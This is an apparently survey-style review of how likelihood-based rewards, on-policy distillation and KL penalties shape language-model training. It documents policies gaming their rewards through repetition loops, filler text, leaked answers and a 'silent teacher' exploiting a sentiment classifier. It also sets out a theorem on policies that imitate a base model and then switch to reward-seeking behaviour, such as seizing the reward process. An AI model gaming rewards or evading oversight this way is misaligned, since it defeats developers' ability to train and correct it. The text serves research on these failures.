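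The paper does not fully explain why reasoning doesn't recover on long answers. It suggests that the model may work things out internally while it writes a long answer, so written reasoning adds little, or that useful long reasoning may take more training to learn. To support the second explanation, it cites earlier work by Tang and colleagues, who used a related reward and trained for about ten times as long. Their model eventually did better than ordinary fine-tuning.

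It is debatable whether this counts as reward hacking, since the model did get better at predicting the reference proofs. But the training was supposed to teach reasoning and did not. The researchers measured only how probable the reference proofs were, not whether the model could write correct ones, so the results provide little evidence about proof quality.

NOVER reports a similar collapse, in which the reasoning shrank to little more than a keyword naming the subject of the question. In other runs the reasoning grew into long, garbled text, which the length adjustment may have encouraged. If L is 1 nat per token, 10 tokens of reasoning give an adjusted perplexity of 1.35, while 1,000 tokens give 1.13, even though the reference answer is no more probable.

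Scoring with a copy of the policy updated every 100 steps, instead of a frozen model, made both failures less common. Adding the bonus for short, effective reasoning and withholding rewards for broken formats allowed partial recovery. With all these measures, training remained stable for over 200,000 steps.

*OPERA* (2026) takes precautions against similar problems. It rewards a self-correction that raises the probability of the reference answer, regardless of the size of the increase. Each further correction receives a smaller reward, which leaves little incentive to keep adding them.

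### Guesses, style and wording

Reasoning can also state the answer without deriving it. The policy can't see y* while it reasons, so it would have to guess or remember the answer. But once the right answer appears in the reasoning, the model can copy it, and the reward is as high as for a full derivation.

The direct evidence for this is thin. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) states that an earlier method, Quiet-STaR, tends to learn to repeat the target word in its reasoning, but reports no experiment of its own on this. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) provides related evidence from a different kind of training, in which student models imitate written solutions. Students trained on solutions written with the answer in view stated the right answer within the first fifth of their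 reasoning in 45% to 49% of cases, compared with about 36% for students trained on solutions written without it. The first group was also less accurate.

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions so that another model can solve them. It penalises a rewrite that makes the answer too predictable, because a large jump in the answer's probability probably means the rewrite has revealed it. A reward for raising the answer's probability can't distinguish such a rewrite from one that helps the model solve the question.

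Zhou and colleagues describe another possible failure, in which the reasoning and the answer disagree. Suppose the policy's reasoning leads to 7 apples, but the reference answer is 6. Training with a log-probability reward usually also teaches the model to write the reference answer after every attempt, however bad the reasoning, so the model would learn to write 6 after reasoning that leads to 7. VeriFree gives such attempts little weight. Zhou and colleagues argue that this failure could occur but did not observe it, and log-probability rewards did about as well as VeriFree on maths under greedy decoding.

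In longer answers, most words have little to do with whether the reasoning was right. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) argues that the few that matter therefore have too little effect on the mean probability. Suppose only five tokens of a 100-token answer depend on the reasoning. Raising their probability from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.03 to the mean. Raising the probability of each of the other 95 tokens by 0.032 adds about as much, and reasoning that merely imitates the style of the reference answer might do that. The paper proposes giving more weight to tokens whose probability varies most between attempts. In a simulation, this weighted score tracked the important tokens much better than the mean did, especially when they made up less than a tenth of the answer. The simulation supports the argument against using the mean, but it doesn't show a policy learning to exploit style.

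Studies have documented that probability rewards undervalue correct answers worded differently from the reference, though the problem seems modest for short answers. If the reference answer is "8/5" and the model is equally likely to write "8/5" or "1.6", perfect reasoning earns a reward of only 0.5. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to a set of maths problems, accuracy improved slightly. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that probability rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases. VeriFree has this problem too, although it avoids the risk of a verifier accepting wrong answers.

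### Ordinary text as the known answer

Any document can supply reference answers if the task is to predict what comes next, so the method can be extended to the huge text collections used in pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. He and colleagues contrast such rewards with a model's confidence in answers it wrote itself, because the text provides an outside standard.

In reinforcement pre-training (RPT), the policy reads the beginning of a text, reasons about how it continues and writes a prediction. Dong and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. For a single-token prediction, the average reward is the probability that the policy predicts the real next token, just as exact-match checking gives the same average reward as VeriFree's reward.

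"Reinforcement Pre-Training" (RPT) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition maths problems and their solutions, skipping tokens that a small model could easily predict. On the hardest tokens in new texts, the original model predicted 20.4% correctly without reasoning and 1.4% with it. After RPT, the model predicted 23.8% correctly with reasoning. RPT also raised accuracy on a separate set of problems from 51.2% to 56.3%, and the advantage remained after further training with checked answers.

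Dong and colleagues argue that an exact match leaves less room for reward hacking. They report roughly the same performance when a wrong prediction receives a reward equal to its own probability, which partly rewards confidence in wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) applies a similar idea to longer segments of text.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use log-probability. The policy writes a thought before the next token of a document, and the reward is

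r = log p(next token | text so far, thought) − log p̄(next token | text so far)

Here p̄ is a slowly updated average of the policy's earlier versions, which predicts the token without a thought. The reward is positive only if the token is more probable with the thought than under this baseline. The average reward over real text equals the reduction in prediction loss.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues give two reasons for updating the baseline slowly. A frozen baseline would fall too far behind the policy, while one that always matched the policy exactly would push the reward towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

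But their update rule compares several thoughts about the same token, so the baseline cancels. Suppose two thoughts give the token probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. With a baseline probability of 0.2, the rewards are +0.69 and −0.69. With a baseline of 0.05, they are +2.08 and +0.69. In both cases, the rewards are 0.69 above and below their average, so the update is the same. The baseline shows whether thinking helps, but it cannot prevent reward hacking because it doesn't affect which thoughts the training favours.

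RLP nevertheless improved reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 30.3% on a set of maths and science tests before training, 30.9% after ordinary pretraining on the same tokens, and 36.0% after RLP. When all three models then received the same further training, the RLP model still led by about 3 points. In a comparison at equal compute, RLP averaged 42.9% and RPT 35.7%.

A thought that only named the right next token would earn nearly the maximum reward under RLP, but it would need just a few tokens. The average score rose from 11.5% with a 64-token limit on thoughts to 42.2% with a 2,048-token limit, which suggests that the longer thoughts did more than name the next token.

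## Students rewarded by a teacher model's probabilities

In on-policy distillation, the policy being trained (the student) generates text and is rewarded based on the probabilities that a second model (the teacher) assigns to that text. The teacher is usually larger or better trained.

On-policy distillation scores every token of the student's own answers. Ordinary distillation trains the student to imitate answers that the teacher wrote, which don't contain the student's own mistakes, so the student gets no practice at recovering from them. Reinforcement learning uses the student's own answers, but a reward for the final result is a single number for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long, and it doesn't show where the answer went wrong.

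### How the teacher's probabilities become a reward

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post that the AI company published in October 2025, describes four steps:

1. Load the teacher, which stays frozen.
2. Let the student write answers to a batch of prompts, and record the probability it gave to each token.
3. Run the teacher over the same text to get the probability it would have given to each of those tokens. The teacher writes nothing itself.
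4. Compute each token's advantage, then make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

If p is the teacher and q is the student, the advantage of token t is

a_t = log p(y_t | earlier text) − log q(y_t | earlier text)

Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.3. The advantage is +0.69 if the teacher gives it 0.6, and −3.40 if the teacher gives it 0.01. If both models give a token 0.99, the advantage is zero, even if the token is useless.

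This rule comes from the reverse KL between student and teacher, which splits into a sum over the tokens of the answer:

KL(q || p) = E_q[log q(y) − log p(y)] = −E_q[a_1 + a_2 + … + a_T]

Maximising the expected sum of the advantages therefore minimises the reverse KL. As with any frozen scorer, this is the same as maximising log-likelihood plus an entropy bonus of weight 1.

Each token changes the text that both models condition on afterwards, so the exact gradient would credit it with the advantages of all later tokens as well as its own. Most implementations simplify this by crediting each token only with its own advantage. Thinking Machines Lab does so because including the later advantages did not improve results in practice. The student then moves towards the teacher's next-token distribution at each point in the text it generates, but it gets no direct signal about which points to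 avoid.

### What the method gains

Developers like on-policy distillation mainly because it is cheap. Thinking Machines Lab quotes these results from the technical report on Qwen3:

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 55.0% | not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

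The company then ran its own version, starting with Qwen3-8B-Base after ordinary distillation on 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised accuracy on the same test from 60% to 70%. By extrapolation, ordinary distillation would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%. On-policy distillation used an estimated 9 to 30 times less computation, depending on whether the teacher's written answers already existed or had to be generated.

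In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu and colleagues describe the method as a standard part of training for recent open-weight models, including Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

The gains seem to come from abilities the student already has. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 1.5 billion parameters. Its teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the same model after reinforcement learning. The student's accuracy on the AIME problems of 2024 to 2026 rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. But the untrained student caught up when it was allowed 256 attempts at each problem. After up to 1,024 attempts and a check by hand, the researchers found no problem that only the trained student could solve. They gave the extra attempts only to the untrained student, so the comparison is uneven.

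*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the untrained model catches up with the trained one when it has enough attempts. On-policy distillation therefore seems to work much like sharpening, except that the teacher's scores determine which of the student's existing outputs become more common. This is only useful if the teacher scores the good outputs highest.

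### Is the reward "unhackable"?

Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable", unlike most reward models, in the sense that a low KL always corresponds to a high probability of behaviour that is desirable "from the teacher model's point of view".

A good score under the teacher's probabilities only means that the student resembles the teacher. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used JustRL-1.5B as the student and its earlier version, from before reinforcement learning, as the teacher. The student lost almost everything it had learned from reinforcement learning. It fell to about the same level when the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student on benchmarks.

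*On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (2025) studies a related problem called teacher hacking, in which a student gets closer to its teacher while moving away from the distribution developers want. This can happen because the teacher only approximates that distribution. To measure it, the paper uses a third model, called the oracle, as the true distribution. The teacher learns from the oracle, and the student learns from the teacher. Teacher hacking appeared when the student trained on a fixed set of responses, and generating new responses during training largely prevented it.

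That result favours on-policy distillation, which uses new responses at every step. But the student writes those responses, so it also controls the text on which the teacher bases its probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher, which solves this problem correctly, gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the wrong approach. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the preceding text.

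A repetition loop is a much more extreme example. In the made-up five-token loop from earlier, the first copy has a log-likelihood of −10 nats under the teacher, and later copies soon have log-likelihoods close to zero. Over 1,000 tokens, the total is −29.5 nats. A student that always writes this loop has zero entropy, so its reverse KL is 29.5 nats. A student that writes sensible answers of the same length but differs from the teacher by an average of 0.1 nats per token has a reverse KL of 100 nats. The looping student gets the better score, although the teacher would write this loop only about once in 6.5 trillion attempts.

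A perfect copy of the teacher would do better still, with a reverse KL of zero. The claim is correct in the sense that no other policy can match that score. But a small student usually can't copy its teacher perfectly, and among the policies it can reach, a degenerate one may score higher than a useful one.

### Loops that the teacher scores highly

Cui and colleagues also reproduced a failure that Li and colleagues had reported. The teacher was Qwen3-4B and the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had no chat training. They stopped answers at 8,192 tokens and trained for 100 rounds. These are the results on the AIME problems:

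| Model | Accuracy | Answers that reached the limit | Answers with severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The training loss fell as smoothly as in the successful JustRL run, in which no answers had severe repetition. Accuracy also rose slightly, so a developer who looked only at loss and accuracy could have missed the problem.

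The teacher favoured these bad answers before training began. Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by their mean advantage per token and divided them into ten groups. With the JustRL teacher, the higher-ranked groups contained shorter answers that were more often correct, but with the Qwen3-4B teacher they contained longer, more repetitive answers that were almost never correct. One answer in the top group, to a problem about a morning walk, repeated "T 10" more than 2,000 times. Larger Qwen3 teachers, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, led to a similar failure.

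Averaging the advantage over tokens probably explains part of this ranking. The expected advantage of a student's token is the negative of the KL divergence between student and teacher at that position, so ordinary text has a negative mean whenever the two models differ. In a long loop, both models predict the next token almost perfectly, and the mean approaches zero. A loop can therefore outrank nearly every genuine attempt when the student is very different from its teacher. The JustRL student started out much more like its teacher, and its answers contained no severe loops for training to reinforce.

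Cui and colleagues add that when most advantages are negative, training mainly lowers token probabilities, some more than others. Tokens in a loop have advantages near zero, so training barely lowers their probabilities.

Yu and colleagues examined how a loop changes the teacher's predictions, using Qwen3-8B as the teacher and the same base student. During training, the share of answers with loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4% on a fixed set of prompts. One answer repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. The researchers then varied the number of repeats in loops the student had written. Sixteen repeats reduced the KL divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63 and made the teacher more certain of the next token.

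Another experiment tested whether the teacher would break out of a loop. The student's answers were cut off 200 tokens after a loop began, and the teacher wrote the next 256 tokens. It continued the loop in 93% of cases. This figure may overstate how often the teacher would get stuck in normal use, because it used greedy decoding, which makes escape less likely than ordinary sampling does.

A student can write text that leads the teacher to assign high probability to the student's next mistake, so it doesn't need to find a fixed string that the teacher overrates. Yu and colleagues call this "student-induced teacher hacking".

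If agreement between student and teacher can be this uninformative, the useful training signal should come from tokens where they disagree. Yu and colleagues tested this by training only on the 60% of tokens with the closest agreement, which raised average accuracy on nine maths benchmarks from 6.9% to 7.2%. Training only on the 20% with the largest disagreement raised it from 6.9% to 14.6%. However, training on the high-disagreement tokens produced longer answers than standard on-policy distillation (about 29,700 tokens compared with 22,400), so choosing better tokens was not enough to stop the loops.

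### Other explanations for the growing length

Answers may also grow longer because the student loses the ability to end them. During chat training, developers often change the token that ends an answer. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *When EOS Tokens Disagree* that Qwen3's base model ends with an end-of-document token, while its chat model tends to use an end-of-turn token.

Suppose an answer is complete and the student gives the end-of-document token a probability of 0.8. The teacher gives that token 0.001 and the end-of-turn token 0.95. The end-of-document token then has an advantage of log(0.001/0.8), or −6.7, even though both models give a high probability to ending the answer. Training makes the student less likely to produce this token, but it can't teach the student to use the end-of-turn token instead, because the student gives that token a probability of about 10⁻¹¹ and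 practically never samples it.

When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B as the teacher, the probability of the student's stop token fell from about 0.8 to almost zero. The student often reached the correct answer early and then filled the remaining space with redundant or repetitive text. Letting the teacher's stop token end an answer as well made almost no difference, because the student didn't write that token either.

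The successful fix added the two probabilities and treated both tokens as the same action. In the example, this changes the advantage of stopping to log(0.951/0.8), or +0.17. Answer length then stayed much closer to the teacher's. The same correction shortened answers in the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, although Llama's answers remained much longer than the teacher's.

This explains an important part of Cui and colleagues' result, because they used the same student and teacher. Nearly all of their trained student's answers reached the length limit, but only 38% had severe repetition. A model that has lost the ability to stop keeps generating text, and it may start looping only later.

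Wang and colleagues blame the averaging of advantages over an answer. If the reasoning has a total advantage A and the student adds filler until the answer has T tokens, the mean advantage is

A/T + (share of filler) × (mean advantage of the filler)

A wrong solution of 100 tokens with a total advantage of −50 has a mean advantage of −0.5 per token. Adding 900 filler tokens with zero advantage raises the mean to −0.05. A student can also raise the mean by writing a safe opening and stopping before the difficult part. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the answers grew until they reached the length limit, and in another they became extremely short. Accuracy fell in both runs while the mean advantage rose.

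However, if each token receives credit only for its own advantage, the mean is not the reward. Averaging then weakens the correction for each mistake when the answer is long, but it does not directly reward the student for adding filler.

Ignoring later tokens can also favour long answers. Every extra token is another chance for the student to differ from the teacher, so the exact reverse KL credits the stop token for avoiding those differences, but the usual simplification leaves this credit out. Yang and colleagues suggest this may explain why, after they corrected the stop tokens, answers still grew early in training.

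Li and colleagues found that the teacher's scores became less reliable later in an answer, and that instability started in the later tokens before spreading to earlier ones. This could make any initial increase in length worse, because longer answers contain more tokens that the teacher scores unreliably.

These explanations are compatible, and mismatched stop tokens can't be the only cause. In Wang and colleagues' run with growing answers, both models had already been through chat training, so they probably used the same stop token. Yang and colleagues also found an exception in K2-Horizon, which has public checkpoints from several stages of training. A student that started from the pretrained checkpoint learned the teacher's stop token, but almost all its answers later grew to the length limit again, even with the correction. Yang and colleagues do not know why.

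### When the teacher's signal restrains loops

Loops stayed rare in some of the experiments in *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The teacher was a frozen copy of the student, Qwen3-4B, that was also given a reference solution, a setup called self-distillation. The objective was forward KL, which compares the two models on many possible next tokens at each position, not only the one the student wrote.

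The researchers ran four versions of this training, each with 200 updates and 30 answers per update. At most 2 of the 30 answers ended in a loop at any update. They repeated all four runs with clipping, a common modification that caps how much each possible token can add to the loss. The clipped runs produced 25 to 450 times as many loops. Each version had only one clipped and one unclipped run, but the difference was large in all four.

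Clipping can reverse the teacher's correction. Suppose the student has just repeated a phrase and only two next tokens are possible, one that continues the repetition and one that ends it.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Contribution to forward KL | After a cap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the loop | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.093 | −0.093 |
| Leave the loop | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.122 | +0.050 |

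Without the cap, the loss is lowest when the student copies the teacher, so training raises the probability of leaving from 0.2 to 0.3. With the cap, the second row adds a constant to the loss as long as its uncapped contribution stays above 0.05. The student can then lower the loss only by making the first token more probable, which pushes the probability of leaving towards zero.

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in the real runs. Within repeated text, the clipped students were less likely than their teachers to leave the loop, while the unclipped students were about as likely as their teachers to leave it.

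This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that the teacher continues loops, but the two experiments differ. Huang and colleagues' student began as a copy of its teacher, and forward KL can raise the probability of a token that leaves the loop even if the student never samples it. Timing may also matter, because a teacher can correct a loop most easily during the first repeat, when it still gives other tokens a reasonable probability. Yu and colleagues tested their teacher only after the loop was well established.

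### Remedies

Several changes to training reduce these failures. The accuracies below come from different sets of maths tests, so only comparisons within a row are useful.

| Remedy | Teacher | Standard method | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring answers that reach the limit | Qwen3-4B | 10.2% | 13.2% |
| Ordinary distillation first | Qwen3-4B | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| TIDE | Qwen3-8B | 6.9% | 20.3% |
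| Clipping the advantages | Qwen3-4B-GRPO | 26.7% | 28.1% |
| Compressing the advantages | Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO | 28.1% | 30.4% |

The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base in every row, except that the second remedy started from a version already trained with ordinary distillation.

Cui and colleagues tested the first two remedies. Masking, which ignores answers that reached the limit, let the student recover after its answers had begun to grow longer. By then, only about 10% of its answers still contributed to training. The gain was smaller with other teachers, at 0.5 points with Qwen3-8B and 2.6 points with the 30-billion-parameter model.

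Starting with ordinary distillation, often called a warm-up, prevented the collapse. The student began with higher accuracy and rarely wrote the kind of answer the teacher overrated. It had probably also learned the teacher's stop token, so this result fits both main explanations for the growing length. Thinking Machines Lab also used a warm-up, which may be why it reported no such collapse in its post.

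TIDE, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, treats two kinds of disagreement differently. The first involves tokens that the student writes too often. A token that the teacher considers nearly impossible has a huge negative advantage, and in their standard run the most negative 1% of tokens accounted for almost half of the total gradient. TIDE replaces the advantage a with

2(e^(a/2) − 1)

This is close to a when a is small but never falls below −2. An advantage of −10, for example, becomes −1.99.

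The second kind involves tokens that the teacher prefers but the student rarely writes. Their median probability under the student was about 0.0002, so the student would need thousands of attempts to sample one. TIDE therefore trains the student directly on the teacher's 16 most probable tokens, which might also correct a mismatch in stop tokens. Both parts of TIDE apply only where the teacher and student disagree most, so most of a loop is left out of training.

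With TIDE, the average answer shrank from 22,395 to 7,294 tokens, and the share without a marked final answer fell from 65.5% to 5.4%. When the student and teacher were already similar, TIDE raised accuracy only from 45.7% to 46.7%. In the difficult setting, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and used no teacher reached 16.3%, much better than standard on-policy distillation.

Wang and colleagues tried two simpler ways to limit extreme advantages. One clips them to a fixed range, and the other compresses them by replacing the size of each advantage, |a|, with log(1 + |a|) and keeping its sign. Compression worked better with the weaker teacher and clipping with the stronger one, but neither gained more than 2.3 points. This clipping differs from the kind that caused loops in self-distillation. It limits the advantage of a token the student wrote but keeps its sign, so the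 correction still pushes the student in the right direction.

*Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (2026) proposes training against the loops directly, by collecting repeated passages from the base model's answers and lowering their probability in the contexts where they occurred. It also proposes training the student on when to stop and when to continue. The penalty is a form of unlikelihood training, which left long loops highly probable in Xu and colleagues' test. A student trained this way might therefore avoid the loops it was trained against but still fall into new ones.

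Adding a reward for correct answers should discourage loops, since a looping response rarely solves the problem, but summing the two rewards does not guarantee stable training. In *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on school maths problems with a weighted sum of a correctness reward and a self-distillation term. Training collapsed at step 221. It also collapsed within 500 steps with the correctness reward alone, so the teacher may not have caused the first collapse. Training remained stable when the researchers put the two signals on a similar scale and reduced the teacher's influence on tokens where the signals conflicted.

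## Likelihood as one term of a reward, and the loss of variety

Developers more often combine likelihood with another reward than use it alone. The other reward measures performance on the task, and developers add the likelihood term to keep the output natural while training raises the task score. The policy may still exploit the task reward in ways the likelihood term doesn't prevent, and sometimes the likelihood term makes the exploit more rewarding.

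### Rules for melodies and molecules

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. The network often got stuck, and 63.3% of its notes belonged to an excessively repeated run. The researchers then trained copies of it with this reward for each note:

reward = log p(note | earlier notes) + (score for following rules) / c

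Here p is the original network, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The hand-written rules included staying in key and repeating short motifs. Two of the three versions of the method also had an entropy bonus.

The likelihood term alone would have encouraged repetition, because the original network gave repeated notes a high probability. The rules penalized each excessively repeated note by 100, and such notes fell to 0.03% or less in all three versions. Listeners preferred all three to the original network. One version, which multiplied the original network's probabilities directly into the policy, still produced some sequences of repeated notes.

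In a second test, the network wrote molecules as strings of characters, with C for carbon and N for nitrogen. The task reward favoured valid molecules that resembled drugs and were easy to make. The network learned to write just "N", or a long chain of carbons that scored unrealistically well on one of the drug measures. Jaques and colleagues then penalised strings that were shorter, or had more carbons in a row, than any in the training data.

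With these guards, the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but a broader drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417 because the molecules had become too simple. Jaques and colleagues attribute this partly to the likelihood term, since carbon was highly probable under the original network.

### A fluency score for summaries

Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021), in *The Summary Loop*, trained GPT-2 to summarise news without any example summaries:

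1. The policy writes a summary within a word limit.
2. A program blanks out 15 keywords in the article.
3. A second model tries to fill the blanks with the help of the summary. The coverage score is the improvement over its attempt without the summary.
4. A copy of GPT-2 trained on news computes the log-probability of the summary, which the program rescales to a fluency score, usually between 0 and 1.
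5. The reward is five times the coverage score plus the fluency score.

The policy learned to repeat phrases and to stop mid-sentence when it reached the word limit. In one case, it wrote every summary in the form "X talks with Y about the Z" and filled in names and keywords from the article. These summaries received a little reward for coverage, but their statements were often false.

Laban and colleagues subtracted 2 from the reward for any of three faults: a repeated three-word sequence, a missing end marker, or a word that had appeared in the same position in more than half of the last 100 summaries. Human summaries scored an average of 1.96 for coverage and 0.61 for fluency, so one penalty cancelled most of the reward for a good summary. Each fault still appeared in 2% to 5% of the final models' summaries.

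These guards covered only faults the researchers had noticed. In a manual check of 200 summaries, 24% contradicted the article and 18% contained an ungrammatical sentence, although their average fluency score was slightly higher than that of summaries written by humans. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that likely sequences of words are not necessarily grammatical.

### The standard form today

Language-model training now usually combines a task reward r with a KL penalty towards a base model p, which acts as a likelihood reward plus an entropy bonus of the same weight:

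E_q[r(y)] − b KL(q || p) = E_q[r(y)] + b E_q[log p(y)] + b H(q)

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that computing the KL divergence exactly is intractable, so training programs estimate it from samples.

Suppose the base model shows some behaviour in one output out of 1,000. A policy that always shows this behaviour, but otherwise follows the base model, has a total KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however long the output is. With b = 0.1, the behaviour increases the overall reward if it adds more than 0.69 to the task reward.

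The penalty protects much better against behaviour to which the base model assigns an extremely low probability. If the behaviour has a log-probability of −1,000 nats, a policy with a KL divergence of at most 10 nats from the base model can produce it only about 1% of the time. The protection therefore depends on how low a probability the base model assigns to bad behaviour.

### Why simple behaviour is cheap

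In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a base model that has learned to predict the actions of trusted people can predict well and still give dangerous behaviour too much probability. As with the faulty model of the coin, training barely penalises the model for giving some probability to things those people would never do. If people never take an action and the model gives it a probability of one in 1,000, a policy that copies the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people.

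Their main theorem concerns an idealised predictor that considers every computer program as a possible explanation of people's behaviour. Each extra bit of program length halves a program's initial weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program H that predicts people's actions well.
2. Construct a second program that behaves like H until some event happens for the first time, and then acts to maximise the reward.
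3. Suppose the second program is k bits longer. Its initial weight is then 2^−k times that of H.
4. Both programs make the same predictions until the event happens, so no earlier data can change the ratio of their weights.
5. When the event happens, the predictor therefore gives reward-maximising behaviour at least about 2^−k of its probability.
6. A policy can imitate the base model until then and switch to maximising the reward, at a total cost of at most k bits, or about 0.69k nats.

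If k is 30, the penalty for the switch is at most 21 nats, even if the policy then acts for a million steps. The event only has to be new and easy to describe, such as the clock reaching a particular round number. More training data helps very little, because there are nearly always simple events that have not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

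The danger also depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward is imperfect and that the highest-scoring policies are harmful, for example because they seize control of the process that supplies the reward. They don't attribute the danger to KL divergence itself, and they show that limiting total variation distance, another common measure, would work worse even if the base model perfectly copied the trusted people.

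### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the base model of Mixtral-8x7B, which had been trained only to predict text. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, the base model wrote the student's lines, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. A sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the policy received that score as its reward. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5.

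The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, but it was either too weak to restrain a policy that had found a high reward or so strong that the policy learned nothing. They instead built the policy so that its total KL divergence could not exceed a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then did the same. Silent exchanges were short, so more of them fit into a 256-token conversation, and each earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. It used much of its budget on the first few replies. After that, silence used little of the budget because the base model assigned a high probability to the pattern continuing, much as it does with a repetition loop. With 10 nats, the teacher could not always keep this up, but it still used nearly all its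 budget trying.

In pairwise comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the untrained teacher better than the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher 88.7%. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, silence became more frequent with 20 nats and stayed about as frequent with 10, even though the KL divergence per token had halved. A low KL divergence per token therefore does not show that the behaviour is close to normal.

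A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the base model does in one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that a teacher repeatedly answers with silence in even one real conversation out of 22,000, so they conclude, without having checked the training data, that the base model overestimates how often this happens.

The experiment supports the claim that simple behaviour is easy for a policy to adopt. It does not test whether pursuing reward in general is equally easy, because silence scored well only because of a quirk in the sentiment classifier. The results also come from only six trained policies, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little.

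### Objections and a proposed alternative

The theorem's predictor cannot exist in practice because no computer can consider every program. Cohen and colleagues accept this but argue that the predictor represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about systems that become more careful and open-minded. This is a reason for concern, but it gives no estimate of how much probability a real network would assign to a harmful switch.

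One proposal is to use a base model that is pessimistic instead of open-minded. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of trusted people's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the action gets 0. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If the true explanation is in the set, the model never gives an action a higher probability than that of the trusted people taking it. A KL penalty towards the model is then at least as strict as one towards the people.

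Nobody knows how to compute this model efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of networks might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible. The networks in an ensemble can all share a fault, as five separately trained image models did in tests by Nalisnick and colleagues.

In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do things people can't. The paper partly concedes this, since it promises "decently-superhuman" performance but not the best possible. Another commenter argued that if developers can predict which rewards would be right in a new situation, they can probably also predict normal behaviour there. Someone replied that people can know what to reward even when they can't predict the behaviour that would achieve it.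 For example, they can recognise a cure for malaria even if finding it took steps no person would have thought of.

A commenter also suggested measuring whether text is normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole conversation. A summary of the silent lesson would probably look strange even if each token looked ordinary. The commenter noted that the idea would need testing.

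### Losing variety without losing fluency

Anyone could recognise the silent teacher's degenerate output from a single conversation. Mode collapse is harder to notice because every output may be fluent and correct, and the problem appears only across many outputs. For example, a chatbot that always answers "California" when asked to name a US state gives a valid answer every time. The summaries about X talking with Y fall somewhere in between. Their wording varied from article to article, but they all used the same template.

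The loss of variety matters for creative writing, for searches that need many different candidates, and for problems that a model can attempt repeatedly, but not when one good answer is enough. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) notes that training with checkable rewards reliably improves accuracy on a single attempt, but often without a comparable gain in the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* reports that this share frequently falls.

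Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. With eight attempts at each, it solves 98% of the problems at least once. If training makes it always solve half of the problems and never the others, its accuracy on one attempt rises to 50%, but the share it solves within eight attempts falls from 98% to 50%.

### Why the usual objective favours one answer

As Korbak and colleagues showed, maximising an expected reward with a single best output leads to collapse, and a KL penalty is supposed to prevent it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that under common settings the objective still favours a policy with little variety, even if training works perfectly. For two outputs A and B, the best policy q satisfies

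log(q(A)/q(B)) = log(p(A)/p(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/b

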